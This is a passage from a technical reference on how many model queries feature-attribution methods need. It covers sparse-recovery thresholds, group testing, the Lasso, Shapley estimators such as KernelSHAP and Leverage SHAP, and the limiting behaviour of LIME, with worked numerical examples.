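| 1 | 5.8 | 11.6 | 84.5 |
| 2 | 10.6 | 13.4 | 80.9 |
| 3 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 78.8 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 16.2 | 77.4 |
| 5 | 22.4 | 17.3 | 76.5 |

With the stronger attributions, ℓ = 5 sets the threshold at about 17 queries, because the information in each answer grows only slowly with ℓ while the number of bits to find grows almost in proportion to it. With the weaker attributions, ℓ = 1 sets the threshold at about 85 queries. The information in each answer is then nearly proportional to ℓ, but locating a single missing feature takes 5.8 bits, compared with 4.5 bits per feature when all five are missing.

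The gap between 77 and 85 is small, so using only the condition for the whole support would cause little error. The gap can be much larger when the attributions differ in size. If four attributions equal σ and the fifth is 0.1σ, the condition for the whole support gives 19 queries, while the condition for the weak feature alone gives 809 (again this reference's arithmetic). A single ratio of entropy to capacity can't show this gap, because almost all the information in each answer concerns the four strong features.

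These thresholds are asymptotic. For 60 features they show which difficulty dominates, and nobody should read them as exact budgets.

### How sharply recovery fails

For the linear model with attributions of comparable size, Scarlett and Cevher prove a strong converse, meaning that if T stays below the threshold by any fixed percentage, the error probability tends to one as d grows. If T stays above it by any fixed percentage, the error probability tends to zero under further conditions, for instance when k stays fixed. They get the stronger result by tracking how far the information in the answers deviates from its average, whereas Fano's inequality uses only the average.

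Their general bounds also cover attributions of random size. Roughly, the error probability is the chance of drawing attributions whose own threshold exceeds T. This is why the error tended to 0.9 rather than one in the counterexample to the query-channel strong converse, where the relevant feature was strong only a tenth of the time.

A user who can tolerate a few mistakes needs fewer queries. Scarlett and Cevher assume normally distributed attributions and require the decoder to find all but a fraction α of them. The conditions for small ℓ then no longer apply, because the decoder may miss a few features and tends to miss the weakest. Among many normally distributed attributions, the weakest tenth contributes only about 0.05% of the sum of squares (this reference's arithmetic), so the saving can be large. With α = 0.1 and strong signals, the upper and lower bounds on T differ by a factor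 of only 1.11.

They also treat answers that report only the sign of the noisy sum, which resembles a service that returns a label without a score. With a fixed number of weak attributions, using only signs multiplies the number of measurements needed by π/2, or about 1.57. The penalty is larger with strong signals. In one such setting, where k is a fixed share of d, numerical answers require a number of measurements proportional to d, while signs require at least a constant times d·√(log d). Their model centres the sum on zero, so both signs are common. But if the prediction being explained is far from the decision boundary, nearly every mask returns the same label and the answers carry almost no information.

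The theory also covers some non-linear measurements. *Support Recovery in the Phase Retrieval Model* (Truong and Scarlett, 2019) applies the same framework to measurements of the squared magnitude of a sum, as in X-ray crystallography, and obtains thresholds of order k·log(d/k) for finding most of the support, with nearly matching constants at high signal strength. But the decoder is given the exact form of the non-linearity, which is unknown when explaining a black-box model.

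### The group-testing limit

A content filter that flags a comment whenever it contains at least one of k banned words works like a pooled test. If hidden words simply disappear, the filter flags a masked comment exactly when the mask has kept a banned word. For noiseless tests of this kind, Scarlett and Cevher show that about

k · log₂(d/k)

tests are both necessary and sufficient when k grows no faster than the cube root of d. Each test should include each item with probability (ln 2)/k, so that about half of the results are positive.

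Adaptive testing also needs at least this many tests, so within the cube-root range it has no asymptotic advantage over random testing. If noise flips each result with probability ρ, the threshold rises to k·log₂(d/k)/(1 − H(ρ)), where H(ρ) is the entropy of one flip, and adaptive tests again gain nothing asymptotically when k grows slowly enough. When k grows faster, Scarlett and Cevher's upper and lower bounds no longer match, so their result leaves open whether adaptivity helps. Their result also doesn't automatically apply to models that return a score.

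The formula underestimates the number of tests needed for small problems. For 5 banned words out of 60, it gives 18 tests. Eighteen yes-or-no answers can form only 262,144 patterns, but there are 5,461,512 possible sets of 5 banned words, so no fixed set of 18 masks can identify the right one more than 4.8% of the time. Identifying it every time requires at least 23 tests.

The density of the masks matters more than this correction. With 5 banned words, the recommended probability of keeping each word is about 14%, and each answer carries nearly one bit. If the probability is ½ instead, the masked text is flagged 31 times out of 32 and each answer carries 0.20 bits. The minimum then rises from 23 queries to 112. (The calculations in this example are this reference's own.) Half-density masks, the usual choice in LIME for images, suit a model that adds up contributions much better than one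 that reacts to any single trigger.

### What Lasso needs

Exhaustive search is hopeless for large d, so the practical question is what an efficient method can do. Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, answered it for the Lasso with independent standard normal weights. The Lasso recovers the support and the signs of the attributions with probability tending to one if T exceeds

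2k · ln(d − k) + k + 1

by a fixed percentage in the leading term, provided that the attributions are not too small. Below that number by a fixed percentage, its chance of success tends to zero.

For 5 relevant features out of 60, the formula gives about 46 queries for the Lasso, compared with 17 for exhaustive search when b = σ. Least squares on all 60 features and an intercept needs at least 61, so the Lasso saves only about a quarter of the queries at this size. If 5 of 600 features are relevant, the Lasso needs about 70 queries and least squares needs 601 (this reference's arithmetic).

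Raising the signal strength hardly helps the Lasso, because b does not appear in the formula. Scarlett and Cevher compare the constants for the Lasso and exhaustive search when the attributions are equal and k grows only as a power of log d. Let c = kb²/σ² be the ratio of total signal to noise. The Lasso needs at least 2k·ln d measurements whatever c is, and exhaustive search needs about 2k·ln d/ln(1 + c). Exhaustive search therefore needs fewer once c exceeds e − 1, or about 1.7. (Scarlett and Cevher put the crossover at 1, which doesn't agree with their formula.) In the example with b = σ, c is 5 and the Lasso needs at least about 1.8 times as many measurements as exhaustive search. With attributions ten times as large, it needs at least about 6.2 times as many.

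The comparison is somewhat biased toward exhaustive search, since their decoder is given k and the sizes in advance and the Lasso is not. But Wainwright finds a gap even without giving his decoder the sizes. If k is a fixed share of d and the attributions are large enough, exhaustive search succeeds with a number of measurements proportional to d, whereas the Lasso needs on the order of d·log d. For much smaller k and attributions of squared size around 1/k, both need k·log d measurements up to a constant factor, so a better algorithm could improve little on the Lasso.

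Gamarnik and Zadik studied the gap in 2017 for attributions that are all zero or one, again with normal weights. They described an all-or-nothing transition, in which the best-fitting support goes from almost entirely wrong to almost entirely right as T passes a critical value. Reeves, Xu and Zadik later proved that when relevant features are few and the signal is strong, no decoder can recover even a small fixed fraction of the support below this value, which is given by the ℓ = k condition. An explanation computed from too few queries may then be no better than a random list of features. The result depends on the nonzero attributions being equal. If some are much larger than the rest, a decoder can find those first.

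Between the critical number and the Lasso's threshold, the answers determine the support, but no known general-purpose method finds it efficiently in this noisy setting. Gamarnik and Zadik found that for T below a small multiple of k·log d, the supports that fit the data well overlap with the true one either heavily or hardly at all. A search that swaps one feature at a time would therefore have to pass through badly fitting supports to reach the true one. They conjectured that this gap in overlap makes the problem computationally hard. The gap is evidence against local search but doesn't prove that every fast algorithm fails.

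The non-linear case has a similar gap. Truong and Scarlett left open how practical decoders could approach their limits. They cite simulations in which a message-passing algorithm succeeded with roughly 2k·log(d/k) noiseless measurements, while a rigorous guarantee for an efficient method with the same kind of measurements required k²·log d, up to a constant.

### Which assumptions fail for explainers

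The sharp results for linear models use weights drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, whereas masks contain zeros and ones. The number of queries needed with masks has the same order of growth, but the theorems' exact constants no longer apply. If LIME keeps each feature with probability ½, a mask entry has variance ¼ instead of 1, so I_ℓ is at most ½·log₂(1 + ℓb²/4σ²). In the worked example with b = σ, this raises the threshold from 17 queries to at least 38 (this reference's arithmetic).

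Uncentred masks cause an extra problem for the Lasso. Wainwright requires that the relevant features together do not predict any irrelevant feature too well. The measure of this must stay below one by a fixed margin, but for raw half-density masks it is k/(k + 1), so the margin disappears as k grows. Fitting an unpenalised intercept solves this by removing the average that all the mask columns share.

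An intercept doesn't solve the problem for KernelSHAP, because most of its masks are nearly full or nearly empty, so features tend to appear and disappear together. With 60 features, any two features differ in only 21% of KernelSHAP's random masks, compared with 50% of LIME's half-density masks. (Both percentages are this reference's own calculations.) Only masks in which the two differ help to decide which one deserves the credit. Scarlett and Cevher's theorems assume independent mask entries, so they cover half-density LIME but not KernelSHAP.

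Binary masks do not in themselves prevent sparse recovery. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse recovery to find which training examples influenced a language model's prediction. It records which examples belong to each of 1,000 subsets, estimates each subset's effect on the prediction, and fits a Lasso to the results. Its largest problem has about d = 11.4 million examples. If k = 50 of them matter, k·ln(d/k) is about 617. That is below 1,000 but does not guarantee recovery, because the paper's recovery lemma leaves a constant factor unspecified and covers only noiseless, exactly sparse influence. The lemma also requires each example to appear in only a few subsets. Attribution got worse when *STRIDE* used dense random subsets instead. This is weak evidence against dense masks in LIME, since changing the subsets also changed what the system learned to imitate.

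The linear theorems assume that noise is independent of the mask, so they don't apply to the house-price model, whose misfit depends on area and location. Scarlett and Cevher's general model does cover it, because it allows an answer to be any function of the relevant mask entries, with or without randomness, and the misfit depends only on these two features, which both belong to S. If the misfit also depends on features outside S, the general model doesn't apply either.

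Exact sparsity is the least realistic assumption for a trained model, where most features probably have some small effect. With independent half-density masks, these small effects behave much like noise. Suppose 5 features have attributions of 1 and the other 55 have attributions of 0.1. Even if the model is deterministic and exactly linear, the 55 small attributions add a variance of 55 × 0.01/4, or about 0.14, to each answer, which is a standard deviation of 0.37 (this reference's arithmetic). Averaging over more masks reduces this variation, so the five large attributions can still be recovered. But the support, as defined, now contains all 60 features, so a threshold calculated for k = 5 applies only with a cut-off above 0.1 for counting a feature.

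## Query bounds for Shapley value estimates

Sparse recovery needs few queries because only k features matter. A user who wants the Shapley values of all d features, including the small ones, can't rely on this, so the guarantees for Shapley estimates don't assume sparsity. Most of them also treat the model's outputs as exact, so the error comes only from the masks that the analyst has not queried.

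The Shapley formula uses the model's answer to every mask. The answer to a mask that keeps the set A counts toward the value of each feature in A with weight (|A| − 1)!(d − |A|)!/d!, and against every other feature. The weights vary widely with mask size. With 20 features, the mask that keeps only feature i has a weight of 1/20 in φᵢ, while any one mask that keeps ten features has a weight of about 1 in 1.8 million. Missing one mask of size ten hardly matters, but there are 184,756 of them, and a small sample may skew the estimate by including too many with high answers.

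### Averaging over random orders

Permutation sampling applies the definition of the Shapley value to m random orders instead of all d! of them. In each order, the movement in the answer when feature i arrives has expectation φᵢ. If all movements lie in a range of width r, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far their average is likely to stray:

P(|estimate − φᵢ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2mε²/r²).

Suppose that every answer lies between −C and C. A movement is the difference between two answers, so it lies between −2C and 2C, and r is 4C. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for m gives

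m ≥ (8C²/ε²) · ln(2/δ).

This number doesn't depend on d. *The Shapley Value in Database Management* (2024) gives the same result, without the constant, as log(1/δ)/ε² sampled orders. The number of features returns when the user wants all d values within ε at once. The failure probability then has to cover d estimates, which turns ln(2/δ) into ln(2d/δ), and each order takes d − 1 new queries besides the empty and the full mask. The total is

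T = 2 + (d − 1) · (8C²/ε²) · ln(2d/δ).

For a model with 20 features and scores between −1 and 1, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, estimating a single Shapley value takes 2,952 orders. That is 5,904 queries, since each order needs one query just before the feature is added and one just after. Estimating all 20 values takes 101,614 queries, about a tenth of the 1,048,576 possible masks (this reference's arithmetic).

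For small problems, the bound can require more orders than an exact calculation. In the house example, area moves the price by 40 or 60, so r is 20. Hoeffding's inequality requires 30 orders to estimate area's Shapley value to within 5 with 95% confidence, but four features have only 24 orders. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) derives bounds for movements with a known range or a known variance, and improves them with stratified sampling. With a black-box model, the analyst usually doesn't know the range or the variance in advance.

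### Leverage SHAP

Permutation sampling needs d − 1 new queries to give each feature one more data point, whereas KernelSHAP's regression uses every model output to estimate every feature's Shapley value. KernelSHAP samples masks in proportion to the regression weight w(s), a choice that Musco and Witter call heuristic. Their alternative, Leverage SHAP, samples each mask in proportion to its leverage score.

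In least squares, a row's leverage score measures how much its fitted value would change if its observed value changed by one unit. A row with a high score contains information that few other rows do. Sampling by leverage is a standard way to approximate a large regression from a few rows, but computing the scores normally requires going through all the rows, and here there are 2^d − 2. Musco and Witter found a formula for the scores that avoids going through every row.

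The attributions have to add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline answer. Give each feature an equal share of that gap and fit only the departures from it, which add up to zero. The regression row for a mask z of size s then becomes √w(s)·(z − s/d), with s/d subtracted from every entry. The squared length of z − s/d is s(d − s)/d. Musco and Witter prove that the full set of rows determines every direction of departure equally well, with a strength of 1/d, so the leverage is d times the squared length of the row:

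leverage = d · w(s) · s(d − s)/d = 1/binom(d,s).

Since there are binom(d,s) masks of size s, the scores for each size add up to one. Leverage SHAP therefore picks a size from 1 to d − 1 with equal probability and then picks a random mask of that size. With 20 features, masks that keep or hide exactly one feature make up 30% of KernelSHAP's draws and 11% of Leverage SHAP's, while masks of size ten make up 2.8% and 5.3%, respectively (this reference's arithmetic). Leverage SHAP's draws don't follow w, so the regression corrects for this by weighting each draw by 1/(s(d − s)).

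The main theorem says that with

O(d·log(d/δ) + d/(εδ))

queries on average, the regression error of the estimate is at most 1 + ε times that of the exact Shapley values, with probability at least 1 − δ. The regression error is KernelSHAP's weighted sum of squares over all masks, including those that nobody queried. The term d·log(d/δ) ensures that the sampled masks can separate every combination of features. The term d/(εδ) pays for averaging out the misfit. The proof controls the misfit only through its variance, which is why this term contains 1/δ, or 20 at δ = 0.05, where Hoeffding's bound for one value has ln(2/δ), or 3.7.

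The theorem bounds the regression objective and not the attribution values. Because the rows determine all directions equally well, however, the conversion is simple. For any estimate with the correct total,

‖φ̃ − φ‖² = d · (regression error of φ̃ − regression error of φ),

where φ̃ is the estimate and ‖φ̃ − φ‖ is the distance between the two lists, the square root of the sum of squared errors. Write M for the regression error of the exact values, which is the weighted misfit. The theorem then guarantees a distance of at most √(dεM). In the house example, M is 50, so ε = 0.1 corresponds to a distance of at most 4.5. If the interaction between area and location were twice as strong, M would be 200 and the distance 8.9. Without the interaction, M would be zero and the estimate exact. (The conversion follows from Musco and Witter's lemma; the figures are this reference's own.)

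Musco and Witter state the dependence in terms of the ratio of the misfit to the part of the answers that the surrogate fits. In their experiments, the error of every regression-based method grew with this ratio, so the dependence isn't just an artefact of the proof.

The proof applies to a version of the algorithm that includes or excludes each pair of masks independently, so the number of queries varies from run to run. The released code instead fixes the number of masks of each size. Musco and Witter expect the guarantee to hold for that version too, but leave the proof to future work.

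### Guarantees for KernelSHAP itself

Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, extended this kind of guarantee to KernelSHAP with its original mask distribution. They also bound the distance directly. KernelSHAP's estimate lies within distance ε of the exact values, with probability at least 1 − δ, once T is of order

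V/(ε²δ) + d·log d·log(d/δ).

V measures how much the misfit varies across the sampled masks. In the notation used here, KernelSHAP's V is the mean squared misfit at each mask size, added up over all sizes and multiplied by 2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1)). For Leverage SHAP, the mean squared misfit at size s has its own multiplier, d(d − 1)/(s(d − s)), and the conditioning term is only d·log(d/δ). With 20 features, KernelSHAP multiplies the misfit at every size by 7.1, whereas Leverage SHAP multiplies it by 20 at size one and by 3.8 at size ten. (The translation and the figures are this reference's own.)

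So neither distribution is best for every model. Leverage SHAP has the smaller V when the surrogate fits badly on half-erased inputs, and KernelSHAP does when the poor fit is mainly on nearly intact or nearly erased ones. Chen and colleagues show that KernelSHAP's V is larger by at most a factor of order log d and can be smaller by nearly a factor of d. In the house example, the two values of V are almost equal, at 611 and 600.

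Calculating V requires knowing the misfit on all the masks, so users cannot evaluate the bounds, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem shows how the required number of queries grows, but users can't use it to confirm that a particular run used enough.

The framework also covers the unbiased variant of KernelSHAP that Covert and Lee proposed. KernelSHAP's regression has to account for how often features appear together, which it estimates from the sampled masks. The unbiased variant uses the exact value, which is known in advance, so its estimate is a plain average with one term per query and is easier to analyse. However, its error depends on the size of the model's outputs instead of the misfit. For the house, with prices measured from the baseline, the mean squared distance after T independent draws is about 611/T for KernelSHAP and 70,000/T for the unbiased variant, so the unbiased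 variant needs about 115 times as many queries for the same accuracy (this reference's calculation).

### Explicit constants and the log d factor

Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, give bounds with explicit constants for the unbiased variant. Earlier proofs often required each of the d estimates to be within ε/√d and then added up the d failure probabilities, which introduces a factor of log d. Li and colleagues bound the whole list at once, using a concentration inequality for vectors that doesn't depend on their length. For KernelSHAP's mask distribution, they obtain

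T = 8C² · d · ln d · ln(2/δ)/ε².

C bounds the absolute value of the model's answer for every mask, and ε is the distance for the whole list of Shapley values. With 20 features, a distance of 0.1 corresponds to a typical error of 0.022 per feature.

The remaining ln d comes from the mask distribution. It disappears if the analyst draws mask sizes with probability proportional to 1/√(s(d − s)), a compromise between KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP that Chen and colleagues had proposed. The requirement becomes

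T = 4C² · d · D · ln(2/δ)/ε², with D = (Σ 1/√(s(d − s)))²,

where the sum runs over the sizes 1 to d − 1. D increases with d but stays below π², or about 9.9. Li and colleagues prove that no other distribution of sizes gives their estimator a smaller bound.

With d = 20, C = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula for KernelSHAP's distribution gives about 177,000 queries, and the formula for the optimal distribution gives about 182,000. The optimal distribution should not come out worse. The likely explanation is that the 8C² formula keeps only the leading term in d. Applying the same inequality to KernelSHAP's exact mask probabilities gives about 199,000. With either version, sampling needs fewer queries than exhaustive evaluation only from d = 18 on. At d = 17, the published formula gives 142,000 queries, but there are only 131,072 masks. (These calculations are this reference's own.)

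These query counts are far above common practice. The SHAP library's KernelSHAP has long defaulted to 2d + 2,048 masks, which is 2,088 for 20 features. With that many queries, the same bound guarantees only a distance of just under 1 for scores between −1 and 1. But the library solves the regression instead of averaging, so the bound does not describe its actual error.

C also depends on how the analyst measures the answers. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so C is 1. Subtracting ½ from every answer leaves the Shapley values unchanged but halves C, which cuts the number of queries to a quarter. Adalina, the algorithm that gives the paper its name, makes a similar adjustment automatically by estimating the mean answer from its own queries and subtracting it. As T grows, its mean squared error approaches the error from subtracting the best possible constant. Adalina's worst-case guarantee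 has larger constants and requires 36C²·d·D·ln(4/δ)/ε² queries, which is about 1.95 million in the example, nearly twice the number of masks.

### Pairing each mask with its complement

Paired sampling queries the complement of every mask it draws, so 0111 always accompanies 1000. Each answer v(z) is the average of the answers to z and its complement, plus half the difference between them. The averages contribute nothing to the Shapley values, and Li and colleagues prove that, for their unbiased estimator, pairing is equivalent to estimating those values from the half-differences alone. Pairing lowers the mean squared error whenever all answers have the same sign, but can raise it when the answers to complementary masks tend to have opposite signs.

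For regression, pairing has a further benefit. An interaction between features i and j adds a multiple of zᵢzⱼ to the answer, and its half-difference is

½ · [zᵢzⱼ − (1 − zᵢ)(1 − zⱼ)] = ½ · (zᵢ + zⱼ − 1),

which is linear in the mask. If no interaction involves more than two features, the half-differences therefore have no misfit at all. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that paired KernelSHAP then returns the exact values, provided there are enough different masks to determine the regression. This explains why the ten queries of runs A and B sufficed for the house: every mask in run A has its complement in run B.

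Permutation sampling gains even more. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that a single order and its reverse are enough when interactions involve at most two features. This takes 2d queries, or eight for the house. Area comes before location in one order and after it in the other, so the average is exact. Interactions among three or more features generally leave a nonlinear remainder, so the estimate again has sampling error.

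### Estimating the error of a particular run

A worst-case bound gives the number of queries needed for the least favourable model, but the user has only one model to explain. Mayer and Wüthrich show that for a fixed model with some misfit, KernelSHAP's errors approach a normal distribution as T grows, with a standard deviation proportional to 1/√T. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many queries. They also give a formula for the standard deviation, which the user can estimate from the model outputs already collected. In a four-feature example, the formula matched the spread of 1,000 repeated runs at 256 draws per run. But four features give only 14 masks besides the empty and full ones, so each run drew most of them many times. With 60 features, a run covers only a tiny fraction of the masks.

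*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how large T must be for such a formula to work when T is far below 2^d. It shows that the leading error of many estimators has the same form. Each estimator behaves as if it subtracted an approximation from the model's outputs and sampled only the remainder. KernelSHAP subtracts the best linear fit, whereas its unbiased variant subtracts nothing. The leading mean squared error is the variance of the suitably weighted remainder, divided by T.

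This leading term accounts for nearly all of the mean squared error once T is of order d·log⁴d for KernelSHAP, or d·log²d for Leverage SHAP. Both results assume bounded answers and a variance that grows in proportion to d. They don't specify the constants, so they don't give a specific number of queries.

Liu and colleagues propose using the formula to reduce the error as well. Their method, EASE, uses some pilot queries to choose the mask distribution and the approximation that make the leading error small, and then estimates the Shapley values from new queries. The approximation must be a function whose Shapley values are easy to compute, such as a linear function or an ensemble of trees.

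### The guarantees side by side

The last column uses d = 20, C = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 wherever the source or derivation supplies constants.

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Assumptions | Queries | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling, by Hoeffding's inequality | Each value within ε | Answers between −C and C | 2 + (d − 1)·8C²·ln(2d/δ)/ε² | 102,000 |
| Leverage SHAP, Musco and Witter | Regression error within a factor 1 + ε | None on the size of the answers | Order d·log(d/δ) + d/(εδ) | – |
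| KernelSHAP, Chen and colleagues | Distance within ε | None, but V is unknown | Order V/(ε²δ) + d·log d·log(d/δ) | – |
| Unbiased KernelSHAP, Li and colleagues | Distance within ε | Answers between −C and C; ε ≤ C√d | 8C²·d·ln d·ln(2/δ)/ε² | 177,000 |
| Unbiased KernelSHAP with optimal sizes, Li and colleagues | Distance within ε | Answers between −C and C; small ε | 4C²·d·D·ln(2/δ)/ε² | 182,000 |
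| Adalina, Li and colleagues | Distance within ε | Answers between −C and C; ε ≤ 2C | 36C²·d·D·ln(4/δ)/ε² | 1,950,000 |
| Leading-error formula, Liu and colleagues | Formula close to the true mean squared error | Bounded answers; variance of order d | Order d·log⁴d for KernelSHAP, d·log²d for Leverage SHAP | – |

Permutation sampling looks cheapest only because its row makes a weaker promise. To bring the whole list within a distance of 0.1 by the same argument, each value has to be within 0.1/√20, and the requirement rises to about 2.03 million queries. Conversely, if answers are bounded, V is at most of order C²·d·log d for both KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP. Their requirements then grow with d and ε much like those of the unbiased variant, except that they contain 1/δ in place of ln(1/δ). (Both comparisons are this reference's own.)

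### What no method can achieve

With a feasible number of queries, no method can guarantee multiplicative accuracy for every model, with each estimate within, say, 10% of the true value. Musco and Witter illustrate this with a model that returns 1 for one secret mask and 0 for all others. Every feature has a nonzero Shapley value, but until the analyst queries the secret mask, the model is indistinguishable from one that always returns 0. If the secret mask keeps 30 of 60 features, there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ candidates, and a billion queries find it with a probability of less than one in 100 million (this reference's arithmetic).

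The example doesn't rule out additive accuracy, because the values in question are below 10⁻¹⁸. If the secret answer were large enough, additive accuracy would fail too, so every additive guarantee needs either a limit on the size of the answers or a term for the misfit. *The Shapley Value in Database Management* describes an exception for multiplicative accuracy. If every nonzero value is provably at least 1/p(n), where p is a polynomial and n is the size of the problem, a sufficiently precise additive estimate is also accurate in percentage terms.

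It is unclear whether anyone has published a lower bound for additive accuracy that matches the guarantees for Shapley values. This reference derives one for a single Shapley value with a short argument of its own. Suppose a separate biased coin flip for each mask permanently sets a model's output to C or −C. The output is C with probability (1 + b)/2 when the mask keeps feature i and (1 − b)/2 when the mask hides it. A second model reverses these two probabilities. Because there are so many masks, the flips average out, and φᵢ is close to 2bC in the first model and −2bC in the second, provided that b is well above 1/d.

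An analyst who can estimate φᵢ to within bC can therefore tell the two models apart. But querying T different masks is equivalent to only T flips of a slightly biased coin, and finding the direction of the bias takes on the order of ln(1/δ)/b² flips. With ε = bC, the analyst needs on the order of C²·ln(1/δ)/ε² queries, which matches Hoeffding's bound for one value up to a constant. Giving every feature its own hidden direction suggests that estimating all d values takes on the order of d·C²/ε² queries, the same growth as in Li and colleagues' bound for the optimal distribution. This extension is only a sketch, and a proof would have to show that finding the d directions takes at least that order of queries.

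The coin argument also applies to Banzhaf values, which average a feature's marginal contributions over all sets with equal weight. Li and colleagues show that a simple averaging estimator with half-density masks needs at most 16C²·d·ln(2/δ)/ε² queries to estimate these values, or about 118,000 in the example.

For regression error, Musco and Witter cite a known limit from active linear regression, where an analyst chooses which rows of a large regression to get answers for. In the worst case, any method needs at least order d/ε answers. Leverage sampling needs order d·log d + d/ε, so it is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. This limit is for linear regression in general, but KernelSHAP's regression always has the same rows and weights for a given d, so a method that exploits their structure might need fewer queries.

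## Query bounds and stopping rules for LIME

The explanation LIME would return after unlimited queries depends on its settings, so the first step is to work out that limit. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives it for tables of numbers, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) for text, and *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) for images. All three papers also bound the number of queries needed to get close to the limit, but the bounds are far too large to use for choosing how many queries to run. The stopping rules BayesLIME and S-LIME are more practical because they use the model outputs collected so far to decide whether to continue.

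### What LIME converges to

For image LIME, with its half-density masks, and a kernel so wide that all masks count equally, the limit for feature j is

φⱼ = 2 · (E[Y | zⱼ = 1] − E[Y]).

This is the average answer over masks that keep the feature minus the average over masks that hide it, which is the feature's Banzhaf value. In the house example, it gives 50, 110, −30 and 0, the same values as the equally weighted fit.

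With a narrower kernel, the limit for one feature also depends on the others. The weight is exp(−D²/(2ν²)), where ν is the kernel width. At the image default of ν = 0.25, an image with half of its super-pixels hidden has a weight of about 0.50, and a fully erased one has 0.0003. These weights change the house attributions to 53.8, 113.8, −29.8 and 0.2 (this reference's arithmetic). The door gets 0.2 even though the model ignores it, because the weight depends on the total number of hidden features. This makes the door's mask entry correlate with the others, so its coefficient picks up a little of the interaction between area and location. The limit of image LIME therefore need not be exactly sparse, even when the model is.

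Tabular LIME works differently. It cuts the range of each feature into p bins (four by default), draws a bin at random for each feature, and then draws a value inside that bin. The mask entry zⱼ is 1 if the new value falls in the same bin as the original one. Each feature that changes bin multiplies the weight by exp(−1/(2ν²)). The limit is

φⱼ = c⁻ᵈ · (p²c² · E[πzⱼY] − pc · E[πY]) / (pc − 1), with c = 1/p + (1 − 1/p) · exp(−1/(2ν²)),

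where π is the weight. Rearranged, this is the weighted average answer when feature j stays in its bin minus the weighted average when it leaves. Here the weight is a product over features, so a feature that the model ignores gets exactly zero. The default width is √(0.75d), which gives even an input with every feature changed a weight of 0.51, whatever d is. The default explanation of a table row is hardly local at all.

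### How many queries the proofs require

Each theorem guarantees that the whole list of coefficients lies within distance ε of the limit with probability at least 1 − δ. For answers between −1 and 1, the required T grows as follows, up to numerical constants.

| Version | Growth of T | Kernel's contribution at the default width |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular | d⁷ · p⁸ · e^(2/ν²) · c^(−4d) · ln(8d/δ)/ε² | About 8 at d = 20 |
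| Images | d⁷ · e^(4/ν²) · ln(8d/δ)/ε² | e⁶⁴, or 6 × 10²⁷ |
| Text | d⁹ · e^(10/ν²) · ln(8d/δ)/ε² | e¹⁶⁰, or 3 × 10⁶⁹ |

The tabular theorem gives an explicit constant, 2¹⁵. With 20 features, four bins, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it requires about 2 × 10²² queries by our calculation, whereas the library's default is 5,000. *GLIME* (2023) gives a bound that also covers the ridge penalty, but it contains a factor of 2^(4d), the fourth power of the number of masks.

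Most of this size probably comes from the proof method. The fitted coefficients are the product of the inverse of a matrix that records how often features appear together and a vector that records how the answers vary with each feature. The proofs bound the error in each part separately, using a worst case for the inverse. For the wide-kernel image limit, the averaging bound for Banzhaf values in the previous section applies to the same target and requires only about 118,000 queries at the same d, ε and δ.

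The dependence on kernel width is partly real, though. If the kernel is so narrow that only masks hiding at most one of 20 features count, half-density sampling produces such a mask about once in 50,000 queries (again this reference's arithmetic), so nearly all queries are wasted.

LIME is easier to analyse without bins or masks. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) studies C-LIME, a continuous variant that adds Gaussian noise to the input and fits a linear function of the original features to the model's outputs. It proves that C-LIME has the same expected output as SmoothGrad, which averages the model's gradients at noisy copies of the input. If the noise is independent across features with standard deviation τ, each coefficient is the covariance between the model's output and that feature, divided by τ².

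A query bound follows from this closed form if the analyst estimates the covariances by simple averages (the derivation is this reference's own). For answers between −C and C, the mean squared distance from the limit is at most C²d/(τ²T), so

T = C²d/(τ²ε²)

queries bring the root-mean-square distance down to ε. With d = 20, C = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 2,000 queries at τ = 1 and 200,000 at τ = 0.1. A more local explanation costs more, but polynomially.

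### A limit that hides a relevant feature

LIME's coefficients can converge to values that misrepresent the model. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) applied a variant of tabular LIME to the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, plus eight features with no effect. At ν = 1, the coefficients settled near 11.4 for the first feature, −4.1 for the second and zero for the rest. At ν = 0.53, the second coefficient vanished too, although the model depends equally on the first two features.

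The variant weights samples by their actual distance from the original input, which pulls the weighted samples toward it. If this pull centres them exactly on the midpoint m of the feature's bin, the weighted average of the feature is the same inside the bin as outside. A linear model then gives the same average answer in both cases, and the coefficient is zero. This happens when

ν² = τ² · (xⱼ − m)/(m − μ),

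where xⱼ is the feature's value and μ and τ are the mean and standard deviation of the unweighted samples. For instance, with μ = 0, τ = 1 and a bin from 0 to 0.674, a feature value of 0.432 disappears at ν = 0.53 (this reference's example).

The library's default version weights each sample by the number of changed bins instead of by distance, so the width has no effect on the limit for a linear model. The number of bins can still cause the same problem. Garreau and von Luxburg sampled training data uniformly between −10 and 10 and explained a linear model at an input near the centre. With four bins the coefficients were clearly nonzero, but with five they were all close to zero, because the middle bin's average matches the average of the other four.

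For nonlinear models, changing the kernel width ν can reverse the sign of a word's attribution. In one text that Mardaoui and Garreau tested, the word "came" counted against the prediction at ν ≈ 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose ν. More queries won't reveal any of these problems, because repeated runs will converge on the same misleading number.

### BayesLIME: stopping when the intervals are narrow

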